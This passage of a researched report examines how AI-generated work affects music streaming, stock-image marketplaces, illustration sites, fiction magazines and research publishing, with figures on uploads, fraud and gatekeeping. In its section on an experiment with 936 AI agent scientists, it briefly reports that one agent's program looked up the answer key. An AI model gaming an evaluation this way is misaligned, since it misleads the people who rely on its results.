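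A musician can pay a distributor a small fee to send a song to all the main streaming services. Most of the selection happens afterwards, through playlists and personal recommendations. Spotify's editors choose the songs for some playlists, such as Today's Top Hits. Software fills others with the most-played songs or, as in Discover Weekly, with songs picked for each listener. Anyone can make a playlist, but Spotify ran the 25 most-followed playlists on its service in 2017.

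Playlist editors pick songs they expect to do well, so a popular song on a playlist might have been just as popular without it. Aguiar and Waldfogel therefore looked at how a song's daily streams jumped when it joined Today's Top Hits and fell when it left. They estimate that a place on the list, which had 18.5 million followers, added almost 20 million streams, nearly a quarter of the average total for songs on the list.

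For new songs, which have no earlier streams to compare with, the researchers used differences in how Spotify ranked the same song on each country's New Music Friday list. First place on the American list added about 14 million streams. Appearing on an automatic list of the world's 50 most-streamed songs added only about 3 million, or 3% of what those songs typically received. The researchers had streaming data only for each country's daily top 200 songs, so their results are less informative about how a small playlist affects an obscure musician.

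Spotify used this power partly to help independent labels. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen found in *Platform Power Struggle* that these labels' share of Spotify's new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Compared with playlists run by the major labels, Spotify's playlists promoted new independent songs more than the songs' later success justified. This shift helps explain why the major labels' share of Spotify's royalties fell, so an editor's choice of songs can move a lot of money between suppliers.

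### Most songs were already unheard

Luminate, which supplies the data for Billboard's charts, counted 253 million tracks on streaming services in its *2025 Year-End Music Report*. An average of 106,000 new tracks arrived each day in 2025, up from 99,000 in 2024.

| Streams in 2025 | Tracks | Share of all tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 120.5 million | 48% |
| 11–100 | 62.6 million | 25% |
| 101–1,000 | 40.7 million | 16% |
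| More than 1,000 | 29.4 million | 12% |

About 55 million tracks had no streams. Almost half of all listening went to 541,000 tracks that each had between 1 million and 50 million streams.

AI can explain only part of this. Fully AI-generated songs were about a tenth of daily deliveries to Deezer in January 2025, and the catalogue was already huge by then. Listeners had been ignoring most new music for years, which supports the view that people can easily disregard extra creative work. In 2025, 1.9 million more tracks passed 1,000 streams than in 2024, which hints that abundance helps, but total listening also grew by almost 10%.

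### How fake plays take real money

Fake plays take money from other musicians, while a song with no plays does them little harm. Most services put a share of their subscription and advertising income into a pool and divide it according to each artist's share of all plays. A subscriber who plays only one band therefore also helps pay other artists.

Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers, each of whom adds $7 a month to the pool and plays 500 songs. The pool is $7,000 for 500,000 plays, or 1.4 cents a play, and a local band with 10,000 plays earns $140. A fraudster then opens ten accounts at $10 each and has bots play their own songs 100,000 times. The pool grows by only $70, while total plays rise to 600,000. The fraudster spends $100 and collects $1,178, and the band's income drops to $118, although its fans played it as often as before.

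AI makes this kind of fraud harder to catch. The service will probably notice if all 100,000 plays go to one unknown song, but a fraudster with 1,000 AI songs needs only 100 plays of each. *How AI-generated songs are fueling the rise of streaming farms* (McEvoy, 2025) describes the case of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician accused of collecting more than $10 million this way with hundreds of thousands of AI songs. McEvoy adds that fake plays distort recommendations, so the fraud can push other musicians' songs down the rankings as well as take their money.

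Deezer's remedy is to pay much less for a subscriber's plays after the first 1,000. If the service in the example paid nothing for plays above 1,000 a month, the ten accounts would have 10,000 paid plays and earn about $139. After paying for the accounts, the fraudster would make about $39 instead of $1,078. Someone with many more accounts could still profit by keeping each one under the cap, but would have to pay for the extra accounts and make each look like a different person.

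### Thresholds and beginners

In early 2024, Spotify stopped paying royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. This limits how thinly a fraudster can spread fake plays and still get paid. The bots in the example produce 1.2 million plays a year, enough for 1,200 songs to reach the threshold. Spread evenly over 2,000 songs, those plays would come to 600 per song and earn nothing.

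The rule also stops payments to honest beginners. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026), Spotify said that 99.5% of plays went to tracks above the threshold, and that those tracks would get the money that tracks below it used to earn. Spotify paid out $10 billion in 2024, so the redirected half a percent would be about $50 million a year. At a typical rate of about a third of a cent per play, a musician whose song gets 900 plays loses about $3, and one who earns $40,000 a year from songs above the threshold gains about $200.

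Deezer's "artist-centric" system can cost beginners a large share of their income. It gives a double boost to artists with at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different listeners. Suppose those artists have 95% of plays and the service counts each of their plays twice. Everyone else's share of the pool falls from 5% to about 2.6%, so beginners lose almost half their income, while the boosted artists gain less than 3%. The 500-listener rule helps keep the boost from a fraudster with ten accounts, but it also excludes a new singer with 300 real fans.

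Believe, which owns TuneCore, a distributor for independent musicians, objects that such systems take money from rising artists and give it to established ones. Believe has a commercial interest, but it is right about the direction of the transfer. Most beginners lose little because they were earning very little anyway. A payment threshold also uses low usage as a proxy for low quality, so a good song that no playlist has carried may earn nothing.

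### The flood at Deezer

Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI music because it has run its own detector since January 2025. The last column of this table is calculated from Deezer's figures for AI tracks and their share of uploads.

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
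| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| July 2026 | nearly 90,000 | about 50% | about 90,000 |

AI uploads rose ninefold in 18 months while the number of other tracks hardly changed. As with books on Amazon, AI music seems to have added to the usual supply rather than replacing it. But the "other" tracks include songs people made with some help from AI, so the output of entirely human music may have fallen. Deezer gave the same figure of nearly 90,000 in October 2026, so growth may have paused, or the company may not have updated the number.

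Deezer (2026) explains that its detector looks for traces that AI music generators leave in the sound, most of which people can't hear. By Deezer's figures, the detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At July's volume, about 180 AI tracks a day would slip through and at most nine human tracks a day would be wrongly flagged, which could still add up to over 3,000 false flags a year. The detector looks only for fully AI-generated songs, and Deezer doesn't usually tag tracks that mix human and AI parts, such as a human singer over AI drums.

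When the detector flags a song, Deezer labels the album and keeps the song out of its recommendations. By October 2026, it had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations, according to Wendel. It also planned to let listeners hide AI music from their search results by the end of the year.

AI songs received 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fake. The measures therefore seem to have protected most of the royalty pool, though only against fraud that Deezer could detect.

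Uploads kept rising anyway. Distributors usually send a song to many services at once, so an uploader who earns nothing on Deezer may still earn something elsewhere, and leaving Deezer out saves almost no effort. A small service can protect its own listeners and royalty pool but has little influence on how much music people upload.

Estimates of the wider damage are shaky. Morgan Hayduk, whose company Beatdapp sells fraud detection, told McEvoy that the industry was losing at least $1 billion a year. Hayduk started from the 18% share of AI tracks in Deezer's uploads in April 2025, but most uploads get few plays, so their share of uploads is a poor guide to their share of the money. If Deezer's later figures held across the roughly $20 billion streaming economy, fake plays of AI songs would make up 0.85–2.6% of all plays, worth about $170–510 million if nobody caught them. Bots also play human-made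 songs, so total streaming fraud could be higher.

### Spotify's AI Persona badges

Spotify at first avoided treating AI music as a separate category. In September 2025, it said it had removed over 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months and announced a filter to stop recommending songs from uploaders who used tactics such as mass uploads and duplicates. It also began supporting voluntary credits that tell listeners how a musician used AI, and promised not to rank songs lower because of them.

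Spotify changed its policy in August 2026, when it announced an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles that don't represent a real person. The badges were due to appear from mid-September. Artists can declare that they are AI personas, and Spotify's reviewers look for others among profiles with large enough audiences. An artist who gets a badge from the reviewers can appeal. By default, Spotify doesn't recommend music from AI personas, though listeners can still search for it or follow the profile.

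The badge describes the artist's identity, not how the music was made. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, notes that much of the music on these profiles is probably AI-generated too, but an AI identity and AI music don't always go together. A real singer could release an entirely AI-generated album under their own name and photograph without getting a badge. A songwriter who writes and records every part without AI but performs behind a realistic AI face could get one and disappear from recommendations. Spotify's reviewers look for photorealistic identities, so an AI act with a cartoon robot picture might escape notice.

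Spotify drew the line there because musicians use AI to many different degrees, while it can usually tell whether a profile represents an actual person. The rule is easier to apply fairly than a limit on AI use, but it filters for honesty about identity more than for quality. It also gives people a reason not to declare an AI persona, since they lose recommendations if they do. People with small audiences are the least likely to face a review.

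McNeal's *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (2026) reports that on 20 October 2026 Spotify said it had taken more than 50 million spam and slop tracks out of recommendations. Spotify also said it had completely removed more than 75 million spam tracks, but it did not say over what period, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). The company had given the same 75 million figure 13 months earlier, so it is unclear how many tracks it had removed since then.

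In *Spotify Is Dancing Around Its AI 'Slop And Spam' Problem*, Holt (2026) criticises Spotify because the 50 million tracks may still be on the service. But a song that never appears in recommendations rarely bothers listeners, and hiding it is a milder penalty than removing it if Spotify has flagged the musician by mistake. Hiding a song doesn't stop bots from playing it, though, so protecting the royalty pool still depends on detecting fake plays.

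Tubefilter (2026) reports that some listeners also complain that unlabeled AI music keeps appearing in their weekly recommendations. The article cites a claim by a group called SlopTracker that 49 AI uploaders have taken about $2.5 million from musicians. In a pooled system, money paid to AI uploaders comes out of other artists' income unless the AI songs bring in extra subscribers. The claimed $2.5 million is tiny next to the $10 billion Spotify paid out in 2024, but it covers only 49 uploaders.

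Spotify is open to some AI music. It has signed agreements with Universal Music Group and the publisher Kobalt for a paid tool that will let fans make AI covers and remixes of songs by participating artists. Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, has also warned that AI slop could overwhelm streaming services. The two positions are consistent if these companies care most about permission and payment, but neither measures how good a song is.

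### Do listeners reject AI music or just not hear it?

If about 85% of plays of AI songs on Deezer were fake, real listening to them made up only about 0.15–0.45% of all plays. This low share may not reflect the public's taste, because Deezer had stopped recommending these songs, and the playlist studies suggest that recommendations can add millions of plays. Low listening is also normal for unknown musicians. Tracks below Spotify's payment threshold received about 0.5% of its plays, and across all services, nearly nine in ten tracks have 1,000 plays or fewer.

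Some AI music found an audience when services recommended it without a label. In the summer of 2025, an AI project posing as a human band called the Velvet Sundown gained millions of streams within weeks. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that its songs appeared in listeners' Discover Weekly lists and on other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. Many listeners presumably thought the band was human, so the plays are evidence that people will listen to such music, but not that they are happy for AI to make it.

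Deezer (2026) reported in June 2026 that 43% of people who moved to it from another service already had AI songs in their playlists. In a survey Deezer (2026) published with the pollster Ipsos in November, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data showed that 57% of people had some.

A single AI song is enough to count someone in these percentages. If people have 500 songs in their playlists and each song has about a 1 in 600 chance of being AI-generated, 57% of people will have at least one. The figures show that AI music has reached many listeners, but it may still be a tiny part of what they play.

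Many people say they don't want songs they know are AI-generated. Luminate found that 44% of American music listeners would be less interested in music if they knew it was made with generative AI, and in the Deezer survey, 60% of streaming users wanted fully AI-generated songs kept out of the main charts. In an earlier Deezer survey, 97% of people failed to tell AI songs from human ones in a blind test, so most listeners can act on this preference only if somebody labels the music.

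### AI acts in the charts

A few AI acts have reached the charts, but some charts are much easier to enter than others. In late 2025, "Walk My Walk" by the AI act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart with about 2,500 sales in a week. Luminate notes that Morgan Wallen needed 5,200 to top the chart a year earlier, and Luke Combs had 11,100 in 2020. Few people buy downloads now that most stream songs. At $1.29 each, 2,500 downloads cost about $3,200, so a promoter could afford to buy first place, though there is no evidence that anyone did so here.

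Xania Monet, an AI singer created by the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, is a stronger example. Jones reportedly received a $3 million advance for the project. "How Was I Supposed to Know?" reached the top 30 of Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart, making Monet the first AI artist on a Billboard radio chart. Radio stations chose to play the song, so it passed a traditional filter that bots can't get past with fake streams. But it is one song on a specialist chart, and some of the interest may have come from the novelty of an AI singer.

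Streaming services could settle much of the question by recommending comparable AI and human songs by unknown artists to randomly chosen listeners, labeling the AI songs for half of the listeners, and counting how often people skipped or saved each song. If people skipped the AI songs more often than the human ones even without labels, they would be rejecting the sound. If they did so only when they saw a label, they would be rejecting the songs because AI made them. If they treated both kinds of song alike with or without labels, the low listening figures would mostly reflect the services' decision not to recommend AI music.

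## Stock images: what happens to human makers when an open marketplace admits AI work?

A large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses, bloggers and newspapers license as illustrations, began selling AI images for some subjects but not others. It labeled the AI images and sold them at the same price as other images. This unintentionally created something close to an experiment on what happens to human makers when a marketplace admits AI work.

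### How amateurs got into the trade

Before 2000, picture agencies filtered mostly by choosing photographers. An agency signed a limited number of professionals, and a client might pay hundreds of dollars to use one picture. iStockphoto, founded in Canada in 2000 as digital cameras were getting cheaper, opened the trade to amateurs and inspected each file instead. Buyers searched by keyword, and the site ranked the results partly by past sales.

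Prices fell sharply. Jeff Howe reported in Wired in 2006 that a museum had been negotiating with a photographer who wanted at least $100 a picture, but instead bought 56 pictures from iStockphoto for about $1 each. Getty Images, one of the biggest traditional agencies, bought iStockphoto that year for $50 million.

iStockphoto's inspectors looked for blur, digital noise, dust spots and visible logos. They also checked that the keywords were accurate and that any recognisable person had signed a release. They couldn't tell whether the signature was genuine, whether a beach was really the one in the caption, or whether anyone would want the picture. Many of these checks tested skill with a camera, so they are of little use against AI images, which never have dust on the lens.

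### What the agencies allow

Getty Images and iStock refuse files that contributors made or modified with generative AI, though they allow limited retouching with AI tools. Getty introduced its ban in 2022 because of unsettled questions about copyright, according to Hyperallergic's *Citing Copyright Concerns, Getty Images Bans AI-Generated Content*.

Shutterstock also refuses AI images from contributors. Its *Content Policy Updates* explains that no individual can prove ownership of an AI image, and that the company can't check whether the artists whose work trained the model were paid. But Shutterstock has its own image generator and adds the results to its library for other customers to license. The reasons both companies give for their bans are about rights, not the quality of AI images.

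Adobe Stock accepts AI images. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require a label if AI added or substantially changed the main subject, but not if it only extended the background. Contributors can't name artists or real people in their prompts, or submit several versions from the same prompt. Adobe also keeps AI work out of its editorial collection, which illustrates news and often shows real brands.

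PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports counts by Robert Kneschke, a stock photo producer. He found 8.5 million AI images in May 2023, or 2.5% of the library, and 313 million in April 2025, or almost 48%. Adobe disputes the share.

This growth caused congestion. In early 2025, Adobe was accepting more than 29 million AI images a month. At five seconds each, checking them would take about 170 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, not counting the time spent on rejected images and everything made without AI. The wait for approval grew from a few days to sometimes more than two months. Many photographers reported a jump in rejections, usually because their pictures were too similar to others in the library. One said their acceptance rate had dropped from 95% to 20% or less.

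In May 2025, Adobe (2025) introduced weekly submission limits. Adobe bases each contributor's limit partly on past sales and acceptance rates, whereas Amazon gives most authors the same limit. This favours people with a good record, and newcomers complained on Adobe's forum that their limits were far lower than established contributors'. In October 2025, a volunteer on the forum still put the AI share of images at about 48%, in *Images are overwhelmingly AI generated* (2025). If this and the earlier estimate are both right, the AI share had stopped growing.

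### A marketplace before and after AI

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies an unnamed platform with almost half a billion images and videos. Buyers pay a subscription for a set number of images, and artists receive 33% of the price. The platform announced in December 2022 that it would accept labelled AI images, and the policy took effect six months later. Artists who hide their use of AI risk losing their accounts.

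The platform didn't allow AI in images of real brands because of copyright concerns, so Goldberg and Lam compared about 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. Their sample had 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

They used difference-in-differences, which treats the change in the brand markets as an estimate of how the other markets would have changed without AI. Suppose new tennis-ball images rise from 40 a month to 88, while new Starbucks images rise from 40 to 44. Without AI, tennis-ball images would presumably also have risen by 10%, to 44, so AI doubled their number.

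The table shows the estimated effects after the policy took effect. The 2026 figures come from *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), the abstract of a talk on what appears to be a revised version of the study.

| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images a month | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
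| Artists making images without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Total sales | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

*When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win* (Waikar, 2025) gives smaller increases from the 2025 version, 78% for images and 39% for sales. Those figures are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, so reading them as percentages understates the increases. A coefficient of 0.786 means the number of images was multiplied by e^0.786, or about 2.19, an increase of 119%.

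The estimate for total sales is the least certain. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, so they assumed that any image that sold did so in its first month. When they instead spread sales over later months, the gain in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%. The loss for images made without AI hardly changed.

The loss of human artists is also hard to interpret. An artist who switched entirely to AI counts as a lost non-AI artist, even though they still sell on the platform. The number of non-AI artists had also already fallen by about 16% in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, so some probably left in protest or because they expected to lose sales.

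Artists might also have switched from making images of tennis balls to making images of Starbucks cups, which would make the loss of non-AI work look larger than it was. To check for this, Goldberg and Lam gave more weight to brand markets whose images were least like those in the AI markets, and got broadly similar results.

### Quality and variety

Goldberg and Lam measured quality with a model trained on images from before the policy to predict which ones would sell. Given one image that sold and one that didn't, the model ranks the one that sold higher about 72% of the time. After AI arrived, the average score of new images rose 0.45 points from about 49.4. The average score of images made without AI rose 0.12 points, which suggests that weaker artists were more likely to leave.

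These are small changes, and a score based on past sales mainly measures whether an image resembles what used to sell, so it could easily miss an error such as a hand with six fingers. Goldberg's 2026 abstract reports larger gains on a new measure, of 10% overall and 2% for images made without AI. But sales among the remaining non-AI artists became more concentrated, which suggests that some of the artists who left had been selling a fair amount.

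The evidence on variety is weaker. The 2025 paper found that AI images were often unlike the images already on sale, but that many resembled one another. Its introduction reports a gain in variety of 28–35%, but its main estimate amounts to only about 6% of the average. According to the 2026 abstract, AI images are heavily concentrated in a few kinds, which may limit their value, while artists working without AI have moved into niches.

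### How buyers can gain while human makers leave

Suppose 100 artists upload 1,000 images a month, 240 of the images sell, and the artist earns $1 per sale. Under the 2025 estimates, admitting AI raises new images to about 2,190 a month and sales to about 355, of which about 164 are of images made without AI. The 78 artists who still work without AI each earn about $2.10 a month, down from $2.40. Buyers find a suitable image about 115 more times a month.

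Because all images cost the same, buyers who chose AI images must have liked them at least as much as the alternatives they saw, unless the ranking put the AI images first. Supporters of open entry predict this gain for buyers, which can occur even if human artists don't benefit.

Total sales rose, so the added images did not make searching too tiresome for buyers. In Goldberg and Lam's model, people stop using the platform when it fills up with poor images, and total sales fall. Each new image did become less likely to sell. Before AI, about 24% of new images in the ordinary markets sold, and the policy lowered that share by about 5 percentage points.

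Output made without AI fell by 17% in markets where most images showed people, compared with 23% in other markets. Artists need a signed release to sell a picture of a real person, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that this requirement helps photographers set their work apart from AI images.

Output made without AI fell by about 13% in the smaller markets and 25% in the larger ones, even though total output grew much more in the smaller ones. This is at odds with the warning in the 2025 paper's abstract that niche markets are particularly at risk. Few people had been making images for these niches, so many of the AI images probably met demand that nobody had been meeting.

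### Illustrators on Pixiv

Artists can lose out to AI even where nobody has to pay to see their work. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies Pixiv, a site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. In October 2022, an image generator from NovelAI made this style much easier to produce. By November, 22% of new illustration posts but only 4% of new comics were AI-generated, because the generator could not reliably keep a character looking the same from panel to panel.

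Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as a comparison group for illustrators. They excluded established creators who took up AI, fewer than 0.5% of the total, so creators switching to AI can't explain the results. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. The drop was 14.3% among creators who linked to commercial sites, such as pages selling subscriptions, and it was disproportionately large among the most prolific 1%.

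Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, which matter because creators try to turn viewers' attention into paid subscriptions and commissions. Suppose people post 100 illustrations a day and viewers bookmark them 1,000 times, or 10 times each. If AI users add 28 equally popular pictures and the total number of bookmarks stays the same, each picture gets fewer than eight.

Uploads and bookmarks fell more for franchises, such as Pokémon, that had attracted more AI pictures, which suggests that illustrators posted less at least partly because of direct competition. They might also have posted less out of general dismay about AI, or to keep their work out of training data. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* examines a motive related to the latter among photographers.

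The most exposed illustrators responded by drawing characters from more franchises and avoiding tags that were common on AI pictures. Comic artists may need to adapt too, since newer generators are much better at keeping a character consistent.

### 3D models that few people bought

AI work seems to have done much worse on CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models that game designers, architects and film-makers use. In August 2026, 404 Media's *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* reported that one in six new models was AI-generated, but that AI models brought in only $1 of every $90 in revenue. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) repeated the figures under a headline saying that AI-generated work has almost no value. *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) also repeated them and included an interview with CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, who said that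 buyers want very high quality and tend to find it in human work.

All three articles use the same data from CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026). From June 2025 to May 2026, AI models made up 17.6% of uploads, 2.6% of purchases and 1.1% of revenue. The sales came from a catalogue that people had been building for many years, not just from that year's uploads, so AI models would have had a small share even if buyers liked them.

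CGTrader says supply grew by 18.5% over the year. If that refers to the whole catalogue, the site added 18.5 models for every 100 it had at the start, and about 3.3 of those were AI-generated. Assuming there were hardly any AI models at the start, they would make up just under 3% of the catalogue by the end of the year. That is close to their share of purchases, so they may have sold about as often as the average model, though for less than half the price. A fairer test would compare AI and human models uploaded in the same month.

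AI's share of purchases also more than tripled during the year, from about 1% to 3.5%. CGTrader's customer survey is better evidence of a quality problem. Of all buyers surveyed, 20% had tried AI models and found them not good enough, 7% used them only with heavy editing, and 5% said they worked well.

### What buyers can see before they pay

A stock image is unusually easy to judge. Someone who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car can see the whole image before paying and knows what it needs to show. A 3D model may look perfect in a preview but fail to print because its surface has gaps. A novel takes hours to judge, so readers can spend time and money on a weak one before they notice. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* argues that AI books gained sales through volume alone, not quality, while stock-image buyers could compare AI images directly with the alternatives.

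But buyers can't tell at a glance where an image came from or whether it is accurate. In the Adobe forum thread *Adobe Stock is no longer fit for professional use*, a video editor describes downloading ten files and discovering only after starting to use them that at least three were AI-generated. A designer may also be satisfied with a picture of a rare bird whose markings are wrong.

Customers who can judge an image at a glance can also generate their own and keep the best one. Adobe reported record earnings for its stock contributors in 2024. In 2026, its president David Wadhwani told investors that "our traditional stock business saw a steeper decline than we expected", according to Pieter12's forum post *Adobe's AI tool is destroying its own stock photo business*. *State of the Art* (Schonauer, 2026) relays a report that customers are turning to Firefly, Adobe's own image generator.

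Contributors on Adobe's forum reply that making a usable AI image takes skill and time. One who has sold AI images for three years says in *Massive spike in "Illustrative Editorial" & "Similar Content" rejections?* (2026) that nearly all of them needed at least 15 minutes of editing. If better generators make that editing unnecessary, people who sell AI images could lose their customers for the same reason photographers did.

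## Magazines, publishers and journals: can human gatekeepers still screen?

A buyer can judge a stock photograph in seconds, but an editor may need several minutes to reject a short story, and a referee may need days to assess a research paper. Congestion therefore threatens editors and referees more than it threatens picture buyers. It affected fiction magazines within three months of ChatGPT's release.

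### Clarkesworld

Clarkesworld is an American science fiction and fantasy magazine that considers stories from anyone. It usually received about 1,100 a month, according to Quartz. Fast Company Middle East reports that it banned fewer than 25 people a month for plagiarised or AI-written stories before October 2022, then 50 in December and just under 120 in January 2023. In NPR Illinois' *A sci-fi magazine has cut off submissions* (2023), its editor, Neil Clarke, said it had received 700 genuine stories and 500 machine-written ones that month by noon on 20 February. He closed submissions that day.

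The machine-written stories sent to Clarke's magazine were very poor, and *A Concerning Trend* (Clarke, 2023) describes them as easy to reject. But the magazine was running out of time to read submissions, and Clarke expected AI stories to become harder to spot.

Clarke blamed people who promote "side hustles" online and circulate lists of magazines that pay. At Clarkesworld's rate of 12 cents a word, a 4,000-word story earned $480. Magazines that paid less or accepted submissions only for short periods had fewer problems. Strange Horizons, another science fiction magazine, said that same week that it had seen no big spike.

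Clarke thought detection software was too unreliable, and too expensive for a small magazine. Other editors might accept work only from authors they knew, or block regions that sent a lot of spam, but Clarke feared this would shut out new and international writers. MetaStellar reported that Clarke's magazine kept few stories in reserve, so it couldn't stay closed for long. It reopened in March 2023 with software that moved suspicious stories to the back of the queue. Staff still checked them, so a wrongly flagged story would wait longer but still be read.

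*Clarkesworld* turned 20 in October 2026, after 241 issues. *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (Liptak, 2026) describes the magazine's submission form as usually the first place to send a new story. Some other magazines became less open. According to Wildhouse Publishing, a small press, *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* also closed online submissions for a time, and some editors turned to writers they already knew.

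### Shy Girl

AI text can also get past a large publisher. In 2026, Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after outside analysts concluded that AI had written most of it, according to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. Hachette had already published the novel in Britain and was preparing an American edition. The author denied using AI and said that an acquaintance who edited an earlier, self-published version had used it. A detector can't establish who used AI because it analyzes only the text.

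Hachette took on the novel after the self-published edition had found readers. Its editors may have judged correctly that the book would sell but missed how it was written. The case shows that a publisher's usual checks can miss AI text, but not how often they do.

### More papers and less informative prose

Research publishing offers better evidence because journals and preprint servers keep records of what people submit. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied about two million preprints posted up to mid-2024. They used the wording of abstracts to estimate when each author started using AI, then compared the author's output before and after. Output rose by about a third on arXiv and by more than half on bioRxiv and SSRN.

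In the same study, among preprints without signs of AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a journal or conference. Among preprints with signs of AI, the more complex ones were less likely to be published. Complex prose used to be a modest sign of a careful author, but an editor who still relied on it would now favour some of the weaker papers.

Submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, rose about 42% after ChatGPT's release, according to figures from Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues (2026) that Bichler and Gopal cite. The journal's editors rejected a high share of the mostly AI-written papers without sending them to referees. Bichler and Gopal caution that this doesn't prove the editors disliked AI prose, because those papers may also have had less substance.

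Desk rejection protects referees by giving editors more work. Suppose a journal used to get 1,000 papers a year and sent half of them to referees. If it now gets 1,420 and its referees can still handle only 500, the editors have to reject 65% without consulting referees, and with less time for each paper.

Submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR have grown much faster, from 7,404 in 2024 to 19,814 in 2026. At about four reviews per paper, the increase requires nearly 50,000 extra reviews. Much of the growth reflects the boom in AI research, so it doesn't measure how many papers AI wrote.

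AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could widen the gap between how fast work is written and how fast it can be checked. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that spent a few weeks producing notes, proofs, code and draft papers. The researchers expected to need months to review this output. The paper also cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

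### arXiv's limits

Submissions to arXiv grew by about 9% a year for three decades, then sped up sharply between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Contaldi (2026), a physicist who had an AI agent do much of the analysis. The speed-up came soon after the release of models that could work on their own for long periods. It was largest in mathematics and generally smaller in experimental fields, where AI can't replace laboratory work.

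More mathematics papers could mean more good mathematics, because AI systems can now produce correct proofs and software can check them. But software can't decide whether a theorem matters or explain it to people. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a project in which mathematicians are trying to extract a readable argument from a machine-checked proof that nobody yet understands.

arXiv has added several barriers. In October 2025, after a surge of AI-generated submissions, it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review, according to *AI-Augmented Research* (2026). This moved the work of screening them to journals and conferences, which were already short of referees. In January 2026, it stopped treating an academic email address as enough for a first-time submitter, so most newcomers now need an established author to endorse them.

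The limit of two submissions a month followed in October 2026. That month's total was still a record 42,152 papers, about 4% more than in September.

Few people were submitting enough papers for the limit to affect them, so the record doesn't show that it failed. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) counted how many mathematics papers each author's name appeared on from January to August 2026. A limit of two a month would have allowed 16, but only 0.49% of authors had ten or more. That was more than double the 0.21% of a year earlier, so very prolific authors are becoming more common, but most of the growth must come from people the limit doesn't affect. A team of five could also post ten papers a month within the limit by taking turns as the submitter.

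### Referees who read only the text

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether referees can find flaws in cheap research just by reading it. Over twelve weeks, 936 AI agents produced 936 studies, mostly about language models, for 35 laboratories run by people. The agents also founded a journal, with other agents as referees. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, or less than four cents each.

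Referees who saw only the text objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. If an editor received equal numbers of flawed and corrected papers, a referee's objection would raise the chance that a paper was flawed from 50% to only 52%. The corrected versions described the original weakness, and the referees couldn't distinguish disclosed weaknesses from hidden ones.

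Checks on the code and data worked much better. The journal's agent editor read the code for three papers and found a serious mismatch with the text in each within 15 minutes. One program, for example, looked up the answer key. A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into tests and ran them on the original data. The main conclusion failed 77 of the 156 tests based on criticisms the referees had called major, and 24 of the 120 based on minor ones. The referees' criticisms were therefore useful for suggesting what to check, but were a poor basis on their own for rejecting a paper.

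Sixteen drafts is a small sample, and the referees were AI systems. Human experts might have done better, but most also judge a paper from its text and seldom rerun the analysis.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that AI agents' research was rated more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. Maier adds that the ratings came from two AI judges, and that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory. In the agents' most popular subject, 20% of their studies introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 90% of human papers. That comparison is unfair to the agents because major conferences had already selected the human papers. Even so, a journal that checks only for errors could fill up with correct studies that few people need.

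### Who pays for each remedy

Editors can reduce the number of submissions or the time each one takes, but every method shifts a cost onto somebody.

| Remedy | Who bears most of the cost | How people might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission fees | Authors with little money | Pay, if acceptance is valuable enough |
| Quotas | Prolific authors | Submit through co-authors or under other names |
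| Endorsement by known members | Newcomers without contacts, and the endorsers | Find a careless endorser |
| Closed lists | All newcomers | Have someone on the list submit the work |
| Lotteries | Good authors who lose the draw | Enter many times |
| AI pre-screening | Authors of good but unusual work | Revise until a similar tool approves |

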